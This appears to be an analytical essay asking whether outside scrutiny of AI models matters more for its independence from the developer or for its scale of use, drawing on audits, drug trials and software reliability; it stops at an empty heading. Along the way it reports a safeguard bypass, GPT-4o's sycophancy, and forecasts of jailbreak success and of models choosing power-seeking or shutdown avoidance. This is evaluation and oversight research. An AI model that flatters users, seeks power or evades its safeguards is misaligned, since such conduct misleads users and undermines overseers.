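# Independence or scale: what makes outside scrutiny of AI models valuable

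## The question, and why public release alone cannot answer it

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release. People outside the company often then find flaws that the tests missed, sometimes within days. Outside scrutiny means any examination or use of a model by people who do not work for its developer, from a customer typing a question to a specialist invited by the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a recent case. The company released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government put it under export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic judged the bypass minor.

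Two things could explain why outsiders find flaws in a model that the company missed. The first is independence. Outsiders lack the company's incentives and may also lack its blind spots, which are flaws that a group of reviewers is unlikely to notice because its members share assumptions or habits. The second is deployment scale, the number and variety of real uses that a model gets, whoever the users are. On this view, a release reveals flaws because it exposes the model to far more people and situations than any test could.

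The difference matters for alignment quality, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. A developer that used its strongest models heavily but never released them would scrutinize them at scale, but not independently. Whether its models would be much less well aligned as a result depends on whether outside scrutiny is valuable for its independence or its scale.

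### How a developer checks a model

Pre-deployment evaluations are tests that a developer runs on a model before putting it to use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time. Offline evaluations scored a model on prepared sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff then talked to it at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. The most capable models also went through red teaming, in which people from inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Finally, a small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, and the company looked at their ratings and usage. An update to GPT-4o that flattered its users got through this process in April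 2025.

OpenAI has since added deployment simulation, which tests how an unreleased model would behave in real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company takes recent user conversations, replaces the older model's last reply with one from the new model, and searches the results for misbehaviour. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its predictions of how often a given misbehaviour would occur after release were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

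Developers also learn from using their own models. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, by staff or by other AI agents, whether or not the public has it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only within the developing organisation. A safety assessment that Anthropic published in June 2026 drew on informal reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal deployment, external red teaming, and a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, with offline tests, automated red teaming, and attempts by insiders and outsiders to get round the model's safeguards (jailbreak testing).

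The developer's own checks therefore already include a good deal of outside scrutiny, from external red teamers and from users in A/B tests. Contrasting "the company's tests" with "the public" misses this, which is one reason to sort the checks by their properties instead.

### Who the outsiders are

Ordinary users are the largest group of outsiders who scrutinise AI models. Academics, journalists, civil-society organisations, regulators and specialised law firms are far fewer, but *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits them with lawsuits, congressional hearings and the redesign or recall of deployed algorithms. Government institutes test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety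 problems that developers then fixed. Rival laboratories also examine one another's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, put 10,000 public prompts to 15 models from four laboratories, including OpenAI.

A model can also harm people and companies that never chose to use it. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose developers attend to the police who use it, while the neighbourhoods being watched may want something quite different. These non-users send no feedback through the product.

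Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. Records of real use usually stay with the developer because the conversations are private. A public release therefore lets outsiders try the model, but usually only the developer can study the records of its use. The company can get some of the benefit of scale from those records even if no outsider notices a flaw.

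### Three parts of independence

Independence means freedom from the developer's incentives, control and assumptions. A reviewer can have any one of these freedoms without the other two.

Incentives affect how hard reviewers look for problems and how seriously they take what they find. Developers compete on capability and speed while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early. Outside auditors are not entirely free of such pressure, because even one whose fee is fixed in advance may expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable report.

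When an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, its scope and whether the results are made public. These reviewers usually work under custom confidential contracts, so the public may learn nothing even from a thorough review, although the developer can still act on the findings.

Shared assumptions can keep reviewers from noticing a flaw. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. Outsiders can miss the same flaws as insiders if they have the same training, read the same papers and use the same tests. When similar reviewers overlook the same flaws, adding more of them helps less than it would if their misses were independent.

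Two of the cases that Raji and colleagues collect show that evaluators can have some parts of independence and lack others. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. Those researchers evidently did not share the company's view of its technology, but they were not free from its control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body with no face-recognition product to sell, had the right incentives. Yet for years it tested commercial systems without measuring how their errors differed between demographic groups, until an outside audit called *Gender Shades* drew attention to the gap.

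### Number and variety of uses

Scale has two parts, and the first can be calculated. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of uses, and each use is an independent draw, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Sheahan and Carroll's example, a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 100,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it keeps red teaming and targeted tests for those.

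Variety affects *p* because *p* depends on the mix of uses as well as on the model. If nothing in the mix triggers the failure, *p* is zero, and no number of further uses from the same mix will reveal the failure.

Sheahan and Carroll have some direct evidence on this. They took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of 2023 and 2024 chats with older models, had newer OpenAI models write the final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. On average, the estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But in six categories that they linked to agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The old chats were plentiful, but most were short and few involved agentic work. OpenAI raises a related concern about its own method, which is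 that past traffic may not match what people do with a more capable model.

But a failure is discovered only if somebody recognises and reports it. If each person who meets the failure does so with probability *q*, the chance of discovery becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. This crude model separates the two explanations fairly well, because scale affects *n* and *p*, while independence mainly affects *q*.

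### Four ways of examining a model

Crossing independence with scale gives four cells. The entries are typical cases, and real arrangements are seldom so pure.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Not independent of the developer** | Staff red team | Internal deployment |
| **Independent of the developer** | Invited evaluator | Public release |

An example with invented numbers shows the problem with the bottom right-hand cell. Suppose a flaw appears once in 100,000 uses. Outsiders recognise it every time they see it, but staff, who are used to the model's behaviour, recognise it only once in a thousand times. An invited evaluator who tries the model 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Staff who use it a million times also have about a 1% chance, because they see the flaw around ten times and rarely recognise it. If the model is released and outsiders use it a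 million times, they will almost certainly find the flaw.

In this example, finding the flaw can't be credited to independence or scale alone, since removing either one brings the chance back down to 1%. Someone who knew only that the public had found the flaw could credit either factor with equal confidence. A long list of flaws found after public releases therefore shows that the two together work better than the developer's tests, but it can't show which one matters.

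The relative importance of independence and scale would differ for other flaws. If a flaw appears in one use out of ten but only an outsider would see it as a flaw, a single invited evaluator is enough. If it is very rare but obvious to anyone, such as a model deleting the files it was meant to edit, staff will catch it as long as they use the model enough. The formula also overstates how likely internal deployment is to catch a flaw, because it treats each encounter as a fresh chance to notice. Colleagues with a common blind spot may miss the tenth instance for the same reason they missed the first.

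Only the two mixed cells, small-scale testing by outsiders and heavy use by insiders, can separate the causes. If a small invited team finds something that a staff red team of similar size missed, the number of uses cannot be the reason. Heavy use inside the company can likewise rule out independence as the reason, if it exposes a flaw that the staff red team missed. And if a few outsiders find a flaw that months of heavy internal use did not expose, that counts against the view that scale is sufficient.

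Even these comparisons can mislead, because invited evaluators often have skills that the developer's staff lack, such as biosecurity expertise, and a company could get those skills by hiring. If evaluators find a problem only because of their expertise, that doesn't show that independence is valuable. The confidential contracts described above also make many invited evaluators less independent than the table suggests.

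Internal deployment has its own complication because staff and the public use models differently. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems with fewer safeguards and much wider permissions, which can change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers don't test models in that way. Engineers' coding sessions, in turn, are unlikely to include much of the deeply personal advice that OpenAI has found people seeking from ChatGPT. So if the public finds something that staff did not, the reason may be that staff didn't use the model in that way, rather than who was looking. Deployment simulation narrows this gap by taking its situations from the public, while the developer still does the judging. It is perhaps the closest available way to get scale and variety without independence.

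### What is at stake for a closed project

A closed project is a developer that uses its strongest models in-house and gives outsiders no access to them. It keeps the top row of the table and loses the bottom row. If the value of outside scrutiny comes mainly from scale, such a project could recover much of what it lost by using its models more heavily and for a wider range of tasks. If the value comes mainly from independence, heavier use would add little, but admitting a few well-chosen evaluators under strict confidentiality might recover much of the loss while giving up little secrecy. If discovery usually requires both at once, as with the flaw in the invented example, neither remedy would help much alone.

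The question matters in practice because companies have reasons to keep systems in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, describes systems used only inside a company as the least transparent to AI researchers, and warns that economic and strategic incentives may quickly increase their number. According to Kwon and Casper, a release normally leads to user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

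Most writers defend one mechanism without denying the other. Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing on incentives and groupthink, but they also want automated monitoring of models in use, because a single assessment goes out of date. OpenAI stresses what it learns from real-world use but also invites external red teamers. Some writers combine the two mechanisms. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects to secret projects because too few people would check the models and those few would be biased. Few writers have weighed the mechanisms against each other, and a company that releases its models has had little need to, since it gets both at once.

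## The case that independence is what matters

Most people who argue for independence do so because they want outsiders to audit AI companies. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because the practice has a poor record in other industries. Raji and colleagues add that an outside audit may work no better than one the company did itself if the company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may look at, and little happens after the audit.

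The argument for independence over scale is that a developer's staff work under the same pressures and share many assumptions. If these stop one employee from noticing or reporting a flaw, they will probably stop the next one too. Staff who use the model more will then encounter the flaw more often, but they won't be much more likely to catch it. An outsider free of those pressures and assumptions could catch it after a few tries.

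### How a developer's position weakens its checks

Pressure to release a model can make a developer test it less thoroughly, because careful testing takes time and a bad result may delay the launch. A bad result may also cost the tester money, since many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, as Brundage and colleagues note. They compare the situation to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they blame partly on Boeing certifying too much of its own work while commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

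A company can also test a great deal and still avoid the hardest questions. According to Raji and colleagues, critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which sells hiring software, of concentrating on fairness while diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works at all. Fairness is easier to put into numbers. Counting a company's tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

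Pressure can also affect how people interpret results. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 3 of 1,000 test runs. It may have a real tendency to do this, or the test may be so artificial that the model would never do it in ordinary use. Both interpretations can be reasonable, but a team with a launch next week has a reason to prefer the second. The team can settle on it without lying, by requiring more evidence for bad news than for good news.

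The developer then decides what to publish. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. HireVue hired a consultancy, ORCAA, to audit its software, but controlled the scope of the audit, announced the findings through its own public relations channels, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Such secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge a product, but it affects alignment quality less directly, because a company that hides a flaw may still fix it. Secrecy makes the model worse only if publicity would have pushed the company to fix a flaw it otherwise left alone, or if an outside reader would have noticed something in the results that staff missed.

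Better incentives would not remove the problem of shared assumptions. Staff may have the same picture of who will use the model, what for, and how it is likely to fail, and they write their tests to fit that picture. Raji and colleagues give an example from content moderation. Companies and regulators often understand hate speech very differently from the people it targets, and some moderation tools have ended up censoring the users they were meant to protect. Well-meaning developers could test such a tool for years against the wrong definition of hate speech.

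### The Gujarat audit trial

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. On paper, the system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit a plant more than three years in a row.

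Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the plants lost their power over the auditors. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
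- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees on average, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

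Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks on some of the plants under the old system to compare the auditors' reports with the pollution the plants actually released.

Under the old system, auditors' reports had little to do with plants' actual emissions. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

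The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued, as auditors under the new system reported 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, which makes this evidence especially useful for separating independence from skill. The same firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often when they worked under the new rules. Neither skill nor scale can explain the difference, because the firms' expertise and the number of visits were the same under both systems.

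The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group. Most of this difference came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The difference in average pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping their most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

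Brundage and colleagues hope for something similar in AI, where a developer that expects an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. But the Gujarat regulator could punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants responded most. Without such penalties, honest audits might have changed the reports but not reduced pollution.

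The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors. Being checked may have mattered too. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been through a backcheck also reported more accurately, even for plants that still chose and paid them, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The trial therefore shows that auditors became more honest when they both stopped depending on the client and started answering to somebody who could catch them out, which is a slightly different claim from the one advocates usually make.

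### Industry-sponsored research

Medicine offers far more data, but nobody assigns drug trials to sponsors at random. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies of how industry funding affects research, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews.

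*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites an earlier edition of a Cochrane review, which drew on 48 papers. The review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported that the product worked and concluded that the treatment was beneficial more often than other studies did, and found harms less often.

The size of the gap varies between comparisons. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 trials and similar studies funded only by industry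 reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

Bias is only one possible explanation for these gaps. A company may pay for a large trial only once it has good reason to think a drug works, and its trials would then succeed more often even without bias. The sponsorship studies can't rule out this kind of explanation, but the Gujarat trial does because it assigned plants to the two systems at random.

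Sponsors have many opportunities to influence a trial, which makes it plausible that they bias the results. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Only one had its data entered by academic authors without involvement from the sponsor or a contract research organisation. Readers can therefore infer little about who handled the evidence from an outside scientist's name on a paper. AI evaluations have the same weakness if the developer chooses which version of a model the evaluator sees or which results the evaluator may publish.

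*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in research done on these cholesterol-lowering drugs before human trials. Studies without industry money estimated larger benefits, even when the comparison was limited to studies in which the investigators did not know which animals had received the drug. One possible explanation is that academics benefit from publishing a striking effect, while a company about to spend heavily on human trials could lose a lot of money if it overestimates the drug's effect.

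If that explanation is right, developers sometimes have an incentive to test their models well. A company that relies on a model to write its own software has good reason to check whether that software works. It has less reason to look hard for problems when the result will decide a launch date or go into a public safety report. The incentive argument is therefore weaker for flaws that hurt the developer and stronger for flaws that mainly hurt users or bystanders, or that take years to appear.

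### Honest reporting is not discovery

A pollution auditor knows what to measure, where to measure it, and what the legal limit is. People who look for flaws in an AI model often know none of these. The trial shows that better incentives make auditors report a known quantity more honestly, but not that they would find a problem nobody had thought of.

In the formula for discovery, *q* is the probability that somebody who meets a flaw both recognises and reports it. So *q* = *r* × *s*, where *r* is the chance of recognising the flaw and *s* is the chance of reporting it once recognised. In the invented example from earlier, staff recognised a flaw once in every thousand encounters. Suppose they also reported only a fifth of the flaws they recognised. Perfect incentives would then make *q* five times larger. A reviewer who recognised the flaw every time would make *q* a thousand times larger,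 even if they were just as reluctant to report it.

The Gujarat trial is mainly evidence about *s*, but it also bears on effort. Under the old system, plants paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, and Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped the measurements and made up plausible numbers. The reforms probably got more auditors to take the measurements as well as report them honestly, which supports the claim that people under the wrong incentives put less effort into looking.

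This carries over fairly well to flaws that developers already know how to test for, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request. Two evaluators can run the same test on the same model and compare results, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. It carries over less well to open-ended red teaming. A second evaluator can confirm a flaw the first reported, but can show that the first missed a flaw only by finding it independently.

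That difficulty may make incentives more important. If a red team reports that it found nothing, its manager can't easily tell whether it searched thoroughly or gave up early. Someone under deadline pressure can cut an open-ended search short with little risk of being caught, while a person who wants to find something will keep going. This argument is reasonable, but the trial doesn't test it. The Cochrane finding on harms comes a little closer, since side effects are often things nobody set out to measure. But sponsored studies might mention fewer harms because researchers missed them, left them out of the paper, or tested safer drugs.

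Computer security uses bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing for AI as well. But a company could offer its own employees similar rewards and protect them from retaliation. If that worked, it would fix much of the incentive problem without outsiders. The main remaining reason to bring in outsiders would be that employees share assumptions.

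Those assumptions bear more directly on *r* than any other part of the independence case, and neither body of evidence tests them. The audit firms in Gujarat were already outsiders, and under the new system they looked for the same pollutants with the same equipment.

### Staff know the model best

One objection is that the developer's staff also want a good model and understand it better than anyone else. They can see how the company trained it, read internal records and run experiments that customers can't. Their careers may also suffer if the model fails in public. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this, but say that companies lack credibility despite their access. They add that outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access needed to judge the risks.

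Other industries face a similar trade-off between familiarity and independence. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But auditors who know a business well also have more relevant expertise, and evidence on whether firms should have to change auditors is mixed. In one study of financial audits, changing the lead partner brought few benefits overall, but companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after the change, which is consistent with newcomers noticing things the previous auditor had stopped seeing.

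The objection is strongest for flaws that take detailed knowledge to find. If a problem shows up only in training records, an outsider with access only to the public product will probably miss it, however honest or imaginative they are. The developer's staff may be the only people with a realistic chance of finding it.

Advocates of auditing reply that this is an argument for giving outsiders more access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings, test versions without safeguards, read incident reports and interview staff. To protect secrets, the auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices. Some developers have already granted unusual access to METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal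 models and non-public information about how the companies use them.

This is a good reply to the claim that only employees can know enough, but it doesn't show that outsiders with the same access would do better than employees. Showing that would require comparing the two on the same model, with similar skills, time and information. The firms in Gujarat that worked under both systems provided something close to such a comparison for the effect of incentives. The evidence from other fields includes no similar comparison for the effect of a fresh perspective.

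### Invited evaluators depend on the developer

A second objection is that most outside evaluators are less independent than they seem, because the developer influences the terms of their access and can refuse them access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may discourage evaluators from publishing, or even pursuing, awkward findings.

METR has tried to remove the financial part of this dependence. On its *Featured Research* page, it states that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it can't accept any made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, because testing the most advanced models is expensive.

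An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access to models. METR lists 22 assessments and labels each by whether the developer was involved. Nineteen are partnerships, and the other three cover Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, that anyone can download. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, an evaluator has to ask the company for access. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called for formal arrangements and commitments on access and said that it did not yet have them. It also asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

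Financial auditing shows the harm that depending on a client's fees can do. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and feared losing a lucrative client. Raji and colleagues report that many people blame this for accounting practices that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Financial regulators now treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. That rule would be hard to apply to firms that audit only the most advanced AI, because so few companies develop it.

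The Gujarat trial suggests that the remedy is for someone other than the client to choose the auditor, pay them and check their work. For AI, Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a levy on the industry, and a fund run by a regulator, but they do not endorse any of these because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Plants in Gujarat also risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, a threat that funding alone can't create. About 30% of the plants in the reformed group still submitted none in a given year, for reasons that ranged from closing down to taking the risk. An AI developer can usually turn an auditor away without any such risk unless a law requires an audit.

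Outsiders who need no invitation avoid much of this dependence. A customer or journalist who tries a public model doesn't have to negotiate a contract, or please the company to get access to its next model. The company can still pressure them. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers studying its advertising system, and how Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. But a company can't vet everyone who uses a public product or decide what they will look for. On the independence view, this freedom from company control is a large part of what a public release contributes, and it would be valuable even if outsiders used the model far less than the company's staff.

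## The case that scale of use is what matters

OpenAI releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each one to prepare the next, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The reasoning is that nobody can write a test that covers everything millions of people will do with a model, so a developer can find some flaws only by letting people use it. If it starts with weaker models, those flaws will do less harm, and the public will have time to get used to the technology.

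The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in November 2025, when he interviewed Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence without first releasing weaker systems. He said he could think of no other engineering field where people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find. Patel said this was mostly because "these systems were deployed to the world", so people could notice and correct failures.

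Sutskever replied that he would expect a gradual release under any plan. Later in the interview, he said he now places more importance on gradual release, but mainly because people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. That is a reason to show people a model even if they never find a flaw in it.

Planes and Linux improved through use, but they also had plenty of independent scrutiny. Government investigators examine air crashes, and anyone can read Linux's code and propose a fix. So the two examples can't show that scale alone would have been enough. A plane crash is also impossible to overlook, while people can easily miss a chatbot's plausible but false answer. The arithmetic of rare failures gives firmer support to the view that scale is what matters.

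### How often a rare failure appears

Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, it would need about 300,000 conversations (roughly three divided by the failure rate). After release, a billion conversations would contain about 10,000 failures.

A clean test result therefore doesn't rule out a large number of failures once a model is widely used. If the developer sees no failures in 10,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. A rate just under that would still produce nearly 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

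These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If people recognise and report only a fraction *q* of them, the chance of discovery becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. Lowering *q* has the same effect on discovery as making the flaw rarer. If *q* is a tenth as large, the developer needs ten times as many conversations to have the same chance of finding the flaw. The table shows the chance of at least one report of a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

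| Share of failures that people recognise and report (*q*) | 10,000 conversations | 1 million conversations | 1 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The case for scale rests mainly on the right-hand column. With a billion conversations, a developer doesn't need perceptive reviewers, because it can expect about ten reports even if people report only one failure in a thousand. It would still have to pick those ten out of all the other complaints it receives, and it would learn nothing if nobody recognized the failure, since *q* would then be zero.

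Finding flaws through public release also means that they can do harm before anyone reports them. If people report one failure in a thousand, a flaw will cause about a thousand failures, on average, before the first report. That may be acceptable for a bad cooking tip, but not for help with a biological weapon, where a single failure could be a disaster. The case for scale through public release is therefore strongest for flaws that do limited harm each time.

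### What software engineers learned from use

Faults in ordinary software vary greatly in how often they cause trouble. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) cites a 1984 study in which Adams, an IBM researcher, found that a small proportion of hidden faults caused most of the failures customers met. Customers usually met these faults early in a product's life. Most of the faults found later caused problems so rarely that Adams thought a typical customer should install a fix only after the fault had caused a problem, because fixes can introduce new faults.

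Adams could work this out because IBM charged customers for machine time, so it knew how much they had used the software. Most public data on software faults include no record of use. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the Adams dataset "tiny" but says it is still one of the few available.

If AI flaws follow the same pattern, ordinary use, unlike a prepared test, tends to reveal the most frequent flaws first. A test reveals whatever its writers thought to include, and they may spend weeks on a problem that almost no user would ever have. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found in testing were in parts of the program that then caused almost no trouble in use. The testers may simply have tested those parts well and removed their faults, but Fenton and Neil could not check this because they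 had no data on testing effort. Even so, a manager who used the test results to predict where customers would have problems would have looked in the wrong places.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out how reliable a program should become if people keep using it and its makers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. If a fault causes failures at a rate λ, the chance that it remains after an amount of use *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*), where *e* is about 2.718. On average, it therefore adds λ*e*^(−λ*t*) to the program's failure rate. Frequent faults add little because the makers have probably fixed them already, and very rare faults add little because they seldom cause failures. The most a fault can add is 1/(*et*), which happens when λ = 1/*t*. A program that started with *N* faults should therefore have an expected failure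 rate of at most *N*/(*et*), however common or rare each fault was.

For example, a program that starts with 100 faults should fail at most once in about 27,000 uses after people have used it a million times. Nobody has to guess in advance what the faults are, which makes this the closest thing to a general theory of why scale works.

But the makers have to recognise the failures. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if it takes *d* failures to diagnose a fault, the limit on the failure rate is *d* times higher. If it takes a thousand failures, the program in the example could still fail once in every 27 uses after a million uses. It would need a billion uses to reach the original limit.

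The theory also assumes that the mix of uses stays stable and that fixing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the limit still holds in the long run even if repairs sometimes introduce new faults. But an AI developer may replace the whole model after a few months, and the new model can have flaws that a billion conversations with the old one could not have revealed. Linux engineers could keep building on code that had survived years of use. An AI developer can't do this in the same way, but it can save the conversations and rerun them on the next model.

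### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer may not need a billion conversations if it can predict what would happen in them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tests a way to do this. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses ninety-nine times may work on the hundredth. The paper therefore measures the probability that each prompt will produce the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether it did so once.

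If the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad answer from *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the earlier formula with a different *p* for each use. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work. People who kept trying would eventually get a harmful answer, although a tester going through the prompts one at a time might see only refusals.

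The most dangerous prompts in a large deployment will probably not be in a small test, so Jones and colleagues estimated how dangerous they would be:

- They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*).
- They took the ten highest scores in the test and plotted each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high.
- Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line, so they fitted one and extended it. The point on the line for a share of one in 100,000, for instance, gives the score to expect from the worst of 100,000 prompts.

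They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

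Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may poorly predict what it would do when given real work.

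These results support the claim that small tests miss failures simply because they use few prompts. In the experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source, so only their number differed. The results also suggest that a developer without a large deployment could learn some of what one would reveal, but only if it knew which behaviour to look for and its test prompts resembled real use.

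The second condition can fail badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the same forecast to abusive prompts from the public WildChat collection, measuring how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was lower than the worst result in the larger set that stood in for deployment. The paper explains that this can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. The forecast extrapolates from the test prompts, so it can't account for a kind missing from them.

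Another shortcut is to make the failures more common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model, measure how often it gives harmful answers to a particular prompt, and correct for the change to estimate the rate in the original. This saves much of the sampling, but someone still has to choose the prompt and define a harmful answer.

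### Replaying real conversations

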